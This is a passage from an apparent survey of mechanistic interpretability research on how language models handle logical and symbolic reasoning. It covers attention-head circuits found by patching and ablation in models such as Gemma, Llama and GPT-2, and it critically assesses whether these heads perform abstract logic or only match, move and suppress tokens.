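A separate experiment does compare "A" with "B". The researchers exchanged the two truth values, so that B became the true premise, and kept asking about C. In Gemma-2-9B, patching the outputs of two of the four fact-processing heads (25.7 and 26.12) and of both decision heads had large effects. These heads therefore carry information that depends on which premise is true and that affects the answer. Head 27.15 also had a large effect, although it is not in the circuit. The researchers suspect that it moves information about truth values, but they did not test this, or whether the 13 heads alone can choose between A and B.

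In Mistral-7B, the same experiment raises doubts about the label "decision head". Patching the decision heads' keys at the facts had little effect, so these heads do not seem to read the truth values directly. Patching their queries at the final colon did have an effect, with a score of about 0.28 for head 19.8. Earlier components thus seem to supply the information about which variable to choose, which the decision heads use to attend to that variable. After writing "A is true", both smaller models also reuse their rule-locating and decision heads to find the rule to cite next. Both uses would fit a more general role of pointing to the next thing to copy.

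### Computing "or" or finding a true fact

All this evidence from the two smaller models concerns "or", which a single true premise satisfies. A model can therefore find the queried rule, look for a true fact about one of its premises and copy that premise's name. The toy OR head described earlier works in much the same way. Mistral-7B's fact-processing heads fit this description, since they attend less to false facts on most problems, but they don't consistently attend most to the right fact.

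Analyzing the first word also limits the conclusion, because that word only names a variable. The truth value of C comes at the end of the proof, after the analysis of these models stops. The experiments therefore show that the rule-locating, rule-mover, fact-processing and decision heads play a causal role, but they don't test whether any head follows the truth table for "or". Chen and colleagues, who studied 11 propositional rules, also object that the problems share one operator structure and need only one step of inference.

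The experiment on Gemma-2-27B provides more direct evidence because its problems vary the operator. The two logical-operator heads mentioned earlier, 23.13 and 23.31, attend to the rest of the queried rule as well as to its operator. Hong and colleagues used path patching to trace how changing the operator affects the answer. Heads 20.16 and 22.13, which also attend to the operator, influence the queries of 23.13 and 23.31, which in turn have the strongest direct effects on the queries of the decision heads. Attention to the operator alone would not show this causal chain from the word "or" to the choice of variable. The chain still does not establish the truth-table reading, because every prompt in the experiment had one true and one false premise.

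The researchers suggest that the 9B model lacks heads of this kind, or that they matter less there. But they never varied the operator when they studied that model, so they could not have detected heads that respond to the difference between "and" and "or". They describe their analysis of the 27B model as less exhaustive because of limited computing resources, but they found that, unlike in the 9B model, some of its fact-processing heads affect the answer directly, without going through the decision heads.

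Small models trained only on this kind of problem show how a logical operator could direct a search. The smallest model to answer every problem correctly had three layers of three heads each and no MLPs. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the first word of the proof from this model's residual stream after the second layer, at the position where the answer begins. The classifier always predicted a true variable for "or" problems and a false one for "and" problems. This was only a partial answer, because the variable could belong to the wrong rule.

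In the third layer, the combined output of two heads identified both premises of the queried rule with over 98% accuracy. These premises and the truth values are enough to choose the right first word. The researchers suggest that the third layer matches the premises to the truth values, although they did not fully verify this. They confirmed that the operator matters by replacing the residual stream after layer two with its value from a prompt with the other operator, which reduced accuracy from 100% to about 71%. The operator seems to determine whether this model looks for a true or a false fact, the alternative to combining truth values raised earlier.

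The small model's steps are also less separate than those in the larger models. At the queried variable, the second layer's heads together write a signal that indicates which kind of rule the question concerns. Subtracting the average signal for single-premise rules made the model consistently give the answer for the two-premise rule. When the same signal was added to questions about the two-premise rule, over 95% of the third layer's attention moved to the queried variable, but the model gave the right start for the single-premise rule less than 10% of the time. The signal therefore controls attention both when it is added and when it is subtracted, but it does not supply the answer.

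### Processing that starts at the question

Hong and colleagues also conclude that the pretrained models are "lazy", doing little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. This fits the order of the circuit, in which processing the facts depends on the heads that locate and move the rule. But changing the queried variable can't show that the models did no earlier processing. Both prompts are identical up to that variable, so the activations before it are identical too, and patching them changes nothing. The researchers acknowledge that they did not analyse how the models process rules and facts before the question.

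*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on a different task. The prompts describe objects in seven boxes, then add, remove or move some of them, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". If CodeLlama-13B kept a running record of every box, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) should recover it at the last word. For objects mentioned in the prompt, probes trained to identify which box held each object stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance is about 12%. Probes trained to identify whether an object was in the box named at the end reached nearly 90%, where chance is about 50%. The researchers also could not decode the updated contents of a box from the sentence that changed them.

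The model appears to gather the relevant information after identifying which box matters. Tang and colleagues traced the retrieval of an object to four groups of heads. The first group links objects to boxes, the next two pass the object's position to the end of the prompt, and the last attends to the object and raises its logit. These steps resemble the locating, moving and retrieving in the logic circuit, although the task contains neither "and" nor "or".

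Even with late processing, a model could encode each fact when it appears and combine it with a rule only after the question. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) set out to decode statements in the prompt, such as "Greg is a nurse", as logical propositions from a model's internal activations.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on school mathematics work out which quantities depend on which before they see the question, even though the task doesn't require it. Hong and colleagues place their three-layer models in the same group because they decoded a partial answer in layer two. They decoded it at a position after the question, so it shows that the models can sort facts by truth value before selecting the rule, but not that they do so before reading the question.

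### Decisions in longer proofs

One word of a short proof is limited evidence for a claim about reasoning. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied proofs of several steps written by five models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were least certain when deciding which premise to use, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply. For each type of decision, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed in a fact, a rule or a premise, so that each prompt in a pair had a different correct choice. They then patched heads at the token just before the decision.

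About 3% of heads, or 30 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a premise or a rule. This held on new problems and in three prompt formats. In Llama, a single head restored over 30% of the difference on average for choosing a rule. The decision to stop comes closest to a test of "and", because the model has to continue if the matching rule needs a second premise. For that decision, the same share of heads restored only about 60–85% of the difference.

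These results extend the causal evidence to whole proofs, but they don't establish roles as specific as "decision head" implies, since late heads that score highly may only pass on a result. Nguyen and colleagues also found that many heads serve several roles. For example, Llama head 17.24 helps choose both premises and rules. The heads that read facts and rules are in earlier layers. Most groups of these heads restored much less of the difference, perhaps because other heads carry the same information.

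The researchers also zeroed about 3% of heads, including reading and decision heads for all three decisions. The share of correct reasoning steps on their own problems fell almost to zero. Phi-4's accuracy on two established tests of deduction, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, fell to 35% and 41%, close to chance. Zeroing random heads did far less damage. The models kept writing in the format of a proof, so they had not simply lost the ability to produce text.

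Removing the heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though by less, so the damage was not specific to deduction. In one example, the model could no longer read the information in the problem. Since the removed heads included those that read facts and rules, a failure to retrieve the premises could explain much of the collapse, even if the model could still reason from them. Nguyen and colleagues add that zero ablation itself may have caused part of the damage.

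## Evidence for heads that handle abstract variables

The circuits for logic problems find a rule by matching a letter in the question to the same letter in the rule. Heads that represent a token's role in a pattern, regardless of which token it is, would be stronger evidence of symbolic processing. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports such heads in Llama-3.1 70B and several other models.

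### A task that word associations cannot solve

Each problem follows one of two rules. Under ABA the third item repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The prompt contains two worked examples and an unfinished one:

- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
- ks ^ ixe ^

The right answer is "ks". If the worked examples had followed ABB, it would be "ixe". Yang and colleagues drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and never reused a token across examples in the same prompt. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on word associations learned in training to predict "ks". An ordinary induction head wouldn't help either, because at the final caret it would copy a token that followed an earlier caret, and "ks" never follows one.

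Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from copying one of the two items in the last line at random. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

### Three kinds of heads

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each with its own heads.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the third item of each worked example. The query and keys compare this item with the two before it. The value carries the matching item's place in the example and not its identity. The second "iac" is thereby marked as an instance of A.
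2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the final caret. They attend to the third items of the worked examples, read the variable stored there and predict that A comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use A as an address. They attend to the item in the unfinished example that holds A, which is "ks", and copy it.

Like the XOR head described earlier, the first stage compares two tokens and writes a value that doesn't depend on what they are. The third stage is what programmers call indirection, in which a variable refers to content stored elsewhere.

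### Separating a variable from a token

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues needed prompts in which the variable changes but the token doesn't, and the reverse. The table shows one example of their design, using letters in place of random tokens.

| Prompt | Worked example | Unfinished example | Rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x y x | p q | ABA | p |
| Variable donor | y x x | q p | ABB | p |
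| Token donor | x y x | q p | ABA | q |

The original and the variable donor have the same answer, "p", but it plays the role of A in one and B in the other. If a head carries the token "p", patching its output from the variable donor into the original run should change nothing. If the head carries the variable B, the model should now choose the second item of the original's unfinished example, "q". The token donor follows the same rule as the original, so patching from it should push the answer to "q" only if the head carries the token itself.

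The mediation score measures this push. If $\ell$ is a logit in the original run and $\ell^*$ the same logit after patching, then

$$s = (\ell^*_q - \ell^*_p) - (\ell_q - \ell_p)$$

Suppose the logits of "p" and "q" are 6 and 2 before patching, and 5 and 4 afterwards. The score is $(4 - 5) - (2 - 6) = 3$. The patch raises the logit of "q" by 3 relative to "p", but "p" still has the higher logit, so a positive score doesn't mean that patching one head is enough to change the answer. Yang and colleagues kept only heads whose scores passed a significance test that limited the chance of any false positives across the whole model to 5%.

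Patching from the variable donor had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the final caret in middle layers. Patching from the token donor also had an effect at the final caret, but in later layers. This order matches the proposed stages. A fairly small number of heads was responsible for each effect.

### Attention, similarity and ablation

The attention patterns also fit the heads' proposed roles. Symbol abstraction heads attend from the third item to the first under the ABA rule and to the second under the ABB rule. Symbolic induction heads attend from the final caret to the third items of the worked examples, and retrieval heads attend to the item that is the answer.

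Yang and colleagues compared these heads' outputs across prompts to test whether the heads represent variables or tokens. If a head represents variables, its outputs should be similar whenever the relevant item is an A, whatever the token, whereas if it represents tokens, they should be similar whenever the token is the same. They then computed how well the measured similarities correlated with each prediction.

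| Heads | Correlation with the variable pattern | Correlation with the token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads' outputs retain some information about the tokens, but part of each output seems not to depend on them. A linear probe trained to distinguish A from B on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens, for both abstraction and symbolic induction heads.

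However, the word "variable" may overstate what the heads represent. In both rules, A is the first item and B is the second, so a head that records "same as the first item" would produce the same results as one that records "A". Yang and colleagues separated variable from position in one test, using four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB. An ordinary induction head matches the preceding token, so a symbolic version might match the preceding variable. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads fitted this hypothesis less well (correlations of 0.33 and 0.29) than the hypothesis that they encode position within the example (0.63 and 0.73). These heads therefore seem to find the corresponding slot in each worked example by its position.

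Yang and colleagues next ablated heads in order of their scores. For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead ablated random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to ablate almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to have the same effect. They call the heads both necessary and sufficient, where "sufficient" means that patching the heads changes the answer as predicted. This is a weaker standard than the one Wang and colleagues applied to the indirect-object circuit, which had to produce the answer with all other heads ablated.

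They tested 12 more models. All those outside the GPT-2 family solved the task almost perfectly with ten worked examples and had all three kinds of heads. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no abstraction heads, which supports the link between these heads and success on the task.

In Llama-3.1 70B, the same three stages appeared in two harder tasks, but often in different heads. One task was to complete letter-string changes, such as "i j k" to "i j l", and the other was to find synonyms or antonyms. Heads' abstraction scores correlated only weakly between tasks (0.08 to 0.20). For symbolic induction heads, scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for the other.

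The letter strings also require more than copying, since the model must turn "k" into "l". Yang and colleagues found that MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads had acted. They suggest that the heads fetch the letter and the MLPs then apply the relation. If so, the heads support the operation but don't perform it.

### Function vectors

Symbolic induction heads turned out to be largely the same heads that other researchers had found by a different route. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They also ran the models on lists with shuffled answers, which no longer indicate a task. They then patched each head's average output on proper lists into the shuffled runs and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A function vector is the sum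 of these average outputs over the heads with the largest effects:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is head $a$'s average output on task $t$.

Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. In Llama 2 70B, it raised average accuracy on six tasks from 8% to 84%. Todd and colleagues stress that the vector triggers the task rather than performing it. It had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later components do the remaining computation.

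Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a head's contribution to function vectors and its symbolic induction score. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.11 with the standard test for induction heads. So despite their name, symbolic induction heads are mostly not induction heads that have become more general.

The overlap with function vectors casts doubt on how abstract these heads are. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (*Causality ≠ Invariance*, 2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as "opposite of", from prompts in different formats. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. When Llama-3.1 70B had to continue from the word "salty", the "opposite" vector from English open-ended examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage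 points. The vector from multiple-choice examples mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, the first character of a multiple-choice answer.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs group by relation across all formats. In each of the four models they tested, at most four of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 function-vector heads. Vectors built from the relation-grouping heads had weaker effects than function vectors, but their effects varied less with the format. The ABA and ABB prompts all had the same layout, so the probe's success on new tokens doesn't show that the probed heads' representation would survive a change of format.

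### From ten worked examples to none

Adding examples to a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it could cause the model to use additional heads. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, examined this possibility in three smaller models, mainly Gemma 2-2B. Gemma 2-2B solves 17% of ABA problems after one worked example, 93% after four and 99% after ten.

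Yang and colleagues' method detected all three kinds of heads after a single example, and mostly the same heads ranked highest as the number of examples increased. Four of the top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five whether the prompt had one, two, four or ten examples. The size of the heads' effects did change, and the score of the strongest symbolic induction head, 14.0, rose from 0.9 to 7.4 on ABB problems. Results for Llama 3.1-8B were similar. In Qwen 3-4B the ranking was less stable, and only one symbolic induction head stayed in the top five.

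Wessel then ran Gemma on prompts with ten examples and patched the heads' outputs into prompts with one example or none. The table gives the accuracy on ABA problems.

| Heads patched | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17% | 1% |
| symbol abstraction | 20% | not applicable |
| symbolic induction | 71% | 31% |
| symbolic induction, donor with different tokens | 54% | 23% |
| retrieval | 67% | 18% |
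| all available stages | 88% | 56% |
| random other heads | 9% | under 1% |

A prompt with no examples contains only two random tokens, so nothing in it indicates a rule. Yet patching 16 of the model's 208 heads from a donor prompt made the model favour the first token when the donor followed ABA and the second when the donor followed ABB. Abstraction heads are not involved here because there are no third items for them to mark.

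Most of these donors had the same unfinished example as the target, so the patch could have carried over the answer token. Wessel replies that simply injecting the answer should have reached the donor's 99%, and that retrieval heads alone achieved far less. This argument doesn't exclude partial injection. The row with different tokens is a cleaner test because its donor never contained the answer. With one example, Gemma kept about 69% of the improvement from symbolic induction heads, Qwen kept 52%, and Llama kept all of it, with 83% accuracy from either donor. These heads seem to carry the rule independently of the tokens in Llama, while part of their signal depends on the tokens in Gemma and Qwen.

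Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from 29 of Gemma's heads and added it to prompts with no examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%, whereas random vectors of the same length reduced it to zero. Ablating the nine retrieval heads lowered accuracy with the vector to 13%, while ablating the seven symbolic induction heads lowered it only to 65% and made no difference on ABB. The vector can therefore largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token.

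This required scaling the vector to 25 times its natural size. At its natural size, it raised accuracy only to 2%, so the experiment shows what the retrieval heads can respond to, but not how strong a signal they normally receive. Wessel also describes the task as essentially a three-column table and a copy operation, and leaves open whether richer reasoning works the same way.

### The same signature without the same heads

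In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB task. The transformers had the same design as GPT-2 Small and saw one worked example per problem. Webb also helped find the three stages in Llama.

These transformers developed symbol abstraction heads. Three heads in an early layer attended to the matching item, and their outputs were similar whenever the rule was the same. But Li and Webb didn't find the other two kinds of heads. Instead, the residual stream at the final position held the two items of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for each role. Over the middle layers, these subspaces appeared to rotate under one rule but not the other, so that the correct token ended up in the subspace the model reads its output from.

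Some of the evidence for this rotation comes from linear probes. Li and Webb trained each probe on problems with one rule to predict whether the first item was the answer, then tested it on problems with the other rule. The answer has role A under ABA and role B under ABB. In the first five layers, the probes' predictions tracked the item's role, and in the last five they tracked whether it was the answer. The probes show where the information changes form, but not which components change it.

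To compare networks with different designs, Li and Webb used an intervention that doesn't depend on heads. They averaged the residual stream at the third item over ABA problems and over ABB problems, then added the difference between these averages to the residual stream on new problems. The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gives the other rule's answer. A high flip rate indicates that the network represents the rule separately from the tokens and uses it.

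The flip rate depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

- With 200 distinct training problems it was near zero, and with 100,000 or more it reached 100%.
- With a vocabulary of 100 tokens it was 5%, and with 500 or more it was close to 100%.
- With 100 tokens but ten rules instead of two, it rose from 5% to 95%.

Li and Webb measured the vocabulary and rule effects when the networks first reached 95% accuracy. With the smallest vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after that point.

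In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A in training and others only as B. When every token was restricted this way, a network could solve the task by learning each token's role. It still answered ordinary test problems almost perfectly, but its flip rate was near zero, and with a small vocabulary it failed when the roles were reversed. High accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of a symbolic mechanism. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a related result for transformers trained to do algebra with symbols whose meaning changed between sequences. The transformers learned strategies based on relations between symbols, such as recognising which one acts as the identity element. They did not develop the geometric representations that researchers have found when symbols keep a fixed meaning.

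The design of the network mattered much less. Transformers that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values still had a flip rate of 100%. An MLP with no attention also reached 100% in each of five runs, but it needed about twice as many training steps. Researchers have long disagreed about whether MLPs can reason about relations. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) discusses a proof by Boix-Adsera and colleagues that MLPs never generalise to unseen symbols on relational tasks, and reports experiments in which they do. Li and Webb's result doesn't settle this, because their training and test problems used symbols from the same vocabulary.

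The comparison with the MLP has two weaknesses. An MLP of this kind has no separate stream for each token, so the intervention changes its whole internal state and can't target the third item. It also takes an input of fixed length, with separate weights for each position, whereas a language model has to find the relevant items wherever they occur in a text. Attention may be much more important for this search. Li and Webb add that they don't know how the MLP implements its solution.

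Even so, an MLP that follows the rule on new combinations of tokens, and changes its answer when researchers change its representation of the rule, has the property that made the heads in Llama look symbolic. Symbol-like processing can therefore happen outside attention heads. This doesn't contradict the results in Llama and Gemma, where patching particular heads changed which rule the model applied. But a high flip rate, or a probe that works on new tokens, is evidence only that symbolic processing happens somewhere in the network. To find out whether the heads do it, researchers have to intervene on the heads themselves.

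## The view that heads only match, move and suppress tokens

Supporters of the view that heads only match, move and suppress tokens accept that a few heads can control a model's answer to a logic problem, but argue that those heads do only what they would do in any other text. Evidence that a head does the same job in tasks that involve no logic would support this view, as would evidence that a model's accuracy depends on wording that makes no logical difference.

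### How GPT-2 Medium completes a syllogism

Syllogisms provide evidence of both kinds. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The expected answer is "C", and B is the middle term that links A to C. The metric is the logit of "C" minus the logit of "B", and the model prefers "C" in 67% of such prompts.

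The researchers corrupted the prompt in two ways and patched clean activations into each corrupted version. Middle-term corruption replaces only the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". The premises no longer connect, so "C" doesn't follow and "B" becomes the expected answer. Patching this version shows which components' output depends on the two Bs matching. All-term corruption replaces every letter but keeps the pattern, as in "All D are E. All E are F. Therefore, all D are". Patching this version with activations from the original prompt shows which heads carry the letters themselves. A head's score is positive if it favours "C" and negative if it favours "B".

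From these experiments, Kim and colleagues reconstructed four steps:

1. **Pull towards B.** Early mover heads such as 9.9 and 12.1 attend from the last position to the first B. They behave like induction heads that match two tokens, "A are", so they favour ending the conclusion in the same way as the first premise.
2. **Detecting the repetition.** Four induction heads (5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2) act at the second B and attend to the token just after the first.
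3. **Suppression.** Head 11.10 acts at the position of C. It attends to the second B more than to any other position and writes a signal against "B".
4. **Moving the answer.** Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 attend from the last position to C and copy it. Head 19.1 attends mainly to the second B and to A, and works against "B".

The evidence for suppression comes from the weights of head 11.10. Kim and colleagues multiplied its value and output matrices by the vectors for the 26 capital letters and found that attending to a letter generally lowers that letter's logit. Path patching showed that the head depends on the four induction heads.

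The link between suppression and the answer is less certain. Head 11.10 writes at the position of C, several tokens before the model answers, so its signal can affect the answer only if later components carry it to the final position. Patching the head shifts the answer, so some of the signal must get there. But Kim and colleagues traced only the head's inputs, not the path from its output to the mover heads.

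None of the four steps requires the model to represent what "all" means. The procedure closely resembles the one GPT-2 Small uses to identify indirect objects.

### Testing the syllogism circuit

Kim and colleagues call a circuit necessary if mean-ablating its heads lowers the logit difference, so "necessary" means only that the heads help. They call it sufficient if it restores the model's performance when all other heads are ablated. They tested necessity by removing the circuit's heads cumulatively, from the latest layers to the earliest, and then tested sufficiency by adding them back from the earliest layers while the other heads stayed ablated. The circuit passed both tests on prompts with letters, and also when numbers replaced the letters or phrases such as "Each … is" replaced "All … are".

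The circuit worked less well on syllogisms written in ordinary words. The researchers wrote some with true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and others with false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). The circuit was necessary for both kinds, but it recovered much of the model's performance only when the premises were true. Other heads must therefore contribute when the premises conflict with what the model has learned about the world.

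Kim and colleagues also tested changing only the subject, such as "men". This shouldn't affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans", because the middle term alone determines which word completes the chain. With letters, the average logit difference didn't change. With words, it fell by 0.66 on average, but the effect varied greatly between prompts (standard deviation 1.27). They conclude that world knowledge contaminates the circuit through additional heads.

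They describe the whole mechanism as error correction, in which later heads undo the early pull towards "B". They consider it a reasoning mechanism that carries over to new content but doesn't involve "generalizable and abstract logical primitives". They contrast it with how human experts systematically apply rules of inference.

The influence of world knowledge only weakly supports that contrast. People also judge syllogisms partly by whether the conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports significant belief bias in most of the language models it tested. If this bias showed that a system doesn't reason logically, it would show the same of most people.

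### Wording that makes no logical difference

Stronger evidence for the deflationary view comes from other forms of syllogism. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on all 15 forms that are valid whatever their terms refer to. Four of them show the pattern:

| Premises | Conclusion | Accuracy | Circuit sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 84% | yes |
| All A are B. All B are C. | All A are C. | 67% | yes |
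| All A are B. No B are C. | No A are C. | 59% | no |
| All A are B. No C are B. | No A are C. | 8% | no |

The last two syllogisms are logically equivalent, since "No B are C" and "No C are B" mean the same thing. Yet reversing the second premise reduces accuracy from 59% to 8%, which means the model nearly always prefers "B".

The circuit may explain why the model does badly when C comes before B in the second premise. Head 11.10 acts at the position of C and suppresses the B that came just before. When C comes first, the second B is at a later position, which the head can't attend to, but the first premise still pulls the model towards "B". In the four forms with this order, the model is right at most 24% of the time. Word order can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy is also only 18% for "Some A are B. No B are C. Therefore, some A are not", where B comes before C.

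The metric is also a limited test of validity. In the original example, "Therefore, all A are B" is a valid conclusion too, because it repeats the first premise. "C" makes the conclusion more informative, but preferring "B" would not be a logical mistake. The same holds for all five forms in which the circuit is sufficient. In seven of the other ten forms, "B" would not follow from the premises, so validity requires the model to reject it, and the circuit is not sufficient for any of these seven. However, all ten of the other forms contain "no" or "not", so the difficulty could lie in negation instead.

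In GPT-2, a circuit of five heads keeps over 90% of the model's performance on simple syllogisms with true-or-false answers. This result doesn't show that the heads compare statements. In the syllogism from Khadka's pruning experiment, statement B matches a true statement A, so copying "true" is enough to give the right answer.

### The same heads in tasks without logic

Two heads in the syllogism circuit do similar work in other tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 Medium on indirect-object sentences and on questions about coloured objects. Prompts in the second task start with a worked example. A prompt might then describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask what colour the pencil is.

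Head 15.14, which copies "C" in the syllogism, was one of the most important movers in both tasks, copying names in the indirect-object task and colours in the other. Head 19.1, which suppresses "B" in the syllogism, attended to the repeated name in the indirect-object task and lowered that name's logit. It had the largest effect of any head in that task.

In the colour task, head 19.1 normally gives the colours little attention, and GPT-2 Medium is right only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues forced the head to divide its attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. The head thus lowers the logit of a colour as readily as that of a name when it attends to that word, so eliminating the middle term is only one of its uses.

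The overlap doesn't include head 11.10, the most distinctive part of the syllogism circuit. Merullo and colleagues found that heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer the movers away from the repeated name in the indirect-object task, so 11.10's role in syllogisms could still be more specialised.

### Copy suppression in ordinary text

Finding a head in two tasks is less informative than finding out what it does across all the text a model might read. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attempted this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled negative name movers. They propose that the head mainly corrects naive copying, in three steps:

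1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. It lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for alternatives such as "war".

To test this explanation, McDougall and colleagues first examined the head's weights for every token in the vocabulary. They used the vector that represents a prediction of a given token as the query input, and the model's early representation of each token as the key inputs. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token received the highest attention score. In 84.70% of cases, the attended token's logit was among the ten that the value and output matrices lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

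They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. For each position, they kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average KL divergence from the full model after this ablation, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the divergence when the head's entire direct effect is mean-ablated. The share of the effect explained is

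$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

This is unusually strong evidence for a role label because it covers a large sample of ordinary web text instead of one template. But the figure depends on the metric, and copy suppression explains only 45% when the effect is measured by absolute changes in the model's prediction error. Each half of the ablation, applied alone, also preserved over 50% of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score is not unique to copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues also recomputed the head's attention using only the tokens the model was predicting. This recovered just 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after they allowed for related words and adjusted the scores for each token, so the head evidently responds to other information as well.

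Copy suppression explains why head 10.7 seemed to work against the right answer in the indirect-object task. The name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. On repeated random tokens, the same head counteracts the induction heads' predictions. McDougall and colleagues conclude more generally that some components "can appear to be using task-specific algorithms" while they follow a broader pattern.

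A copy-suppression head could help with syllogisms without representing the premises. Early heads predict "B", which already occurs in the text, so copy suppression at the last position would lower the logit of "B" below that of "C". It is unclear whether head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium works this way. In the indirect-object task, it attends to the repeated, wrong name, while head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small attends to the right name because the mover heads predict it. Both heads suppress the tokens they attend to, but they seem to select those tokens differently.

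### Splitting, transmitting and retrieving facts

These experiments used simple templates and models from 2019. Chen and colleagues tested four newer models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 11 rules of propositional logic. A typical prompt gives facts and then an expression, such as "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", and the model must immediately answer "True" or "False". About half the problems need an intermediate result. Each problem also has a version with the expression before the facts.

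The researchers sorted important heads into three groups. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between clauses. Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather information within a clause and pass it to the clause's last token. Fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False". All three descriptions fit the deflationary view, since none includes "and", "or" or "not".

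But the method could not have found a head that applies an operator, so the absence of such heads from the results is not evidence that the models lack them. Chen and colleagues selected heads whose ablation reduced support for the right answer. They then scored each head on statistics such as how much it attended to facts, to boundaries between clauses and to tokens in its own clause, and gave it whichever of the three labels scored highest. A head that combined two truth values would also have received one of these labels.

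The researchers checked the labels by mean-ablating the top heads in each group and comparing the damage with that from ablating random heads outside the selected pool. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B with the facts first. Each number shows how much ablation changed the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, a difference that ranges from −1 to 1.

| Heads ablated | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads |
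|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Top heads of all three groups | −0.39 | −0.53 | −0.62 | −0.81 |
| Random other heads | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

The labelled heads clearly matter in this model, and random heads do not. Chen and colleagues say that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads however many are removed, but in this model transmission heads matter more when only 8 or 16 are removed. The comparison with random heads supports the labels less than it seems to. The labelled heads came from a pool chosen because removing those heads did damage, so removing heads from outside the pool should do less damage whether or not the labels are right.

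The results for Llama and Mistral were less clear. Before ablation, Llama's accuracy with the facts first was about 60%, not far above chance. Ablating eight labelled heads lowered it to about 55%, and ablating more made almost no further difference, whichever group they came from. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply whether the researchers ablated labelled heads or random ones. The groups therefore have distinct effects only in the Qwen3 models.

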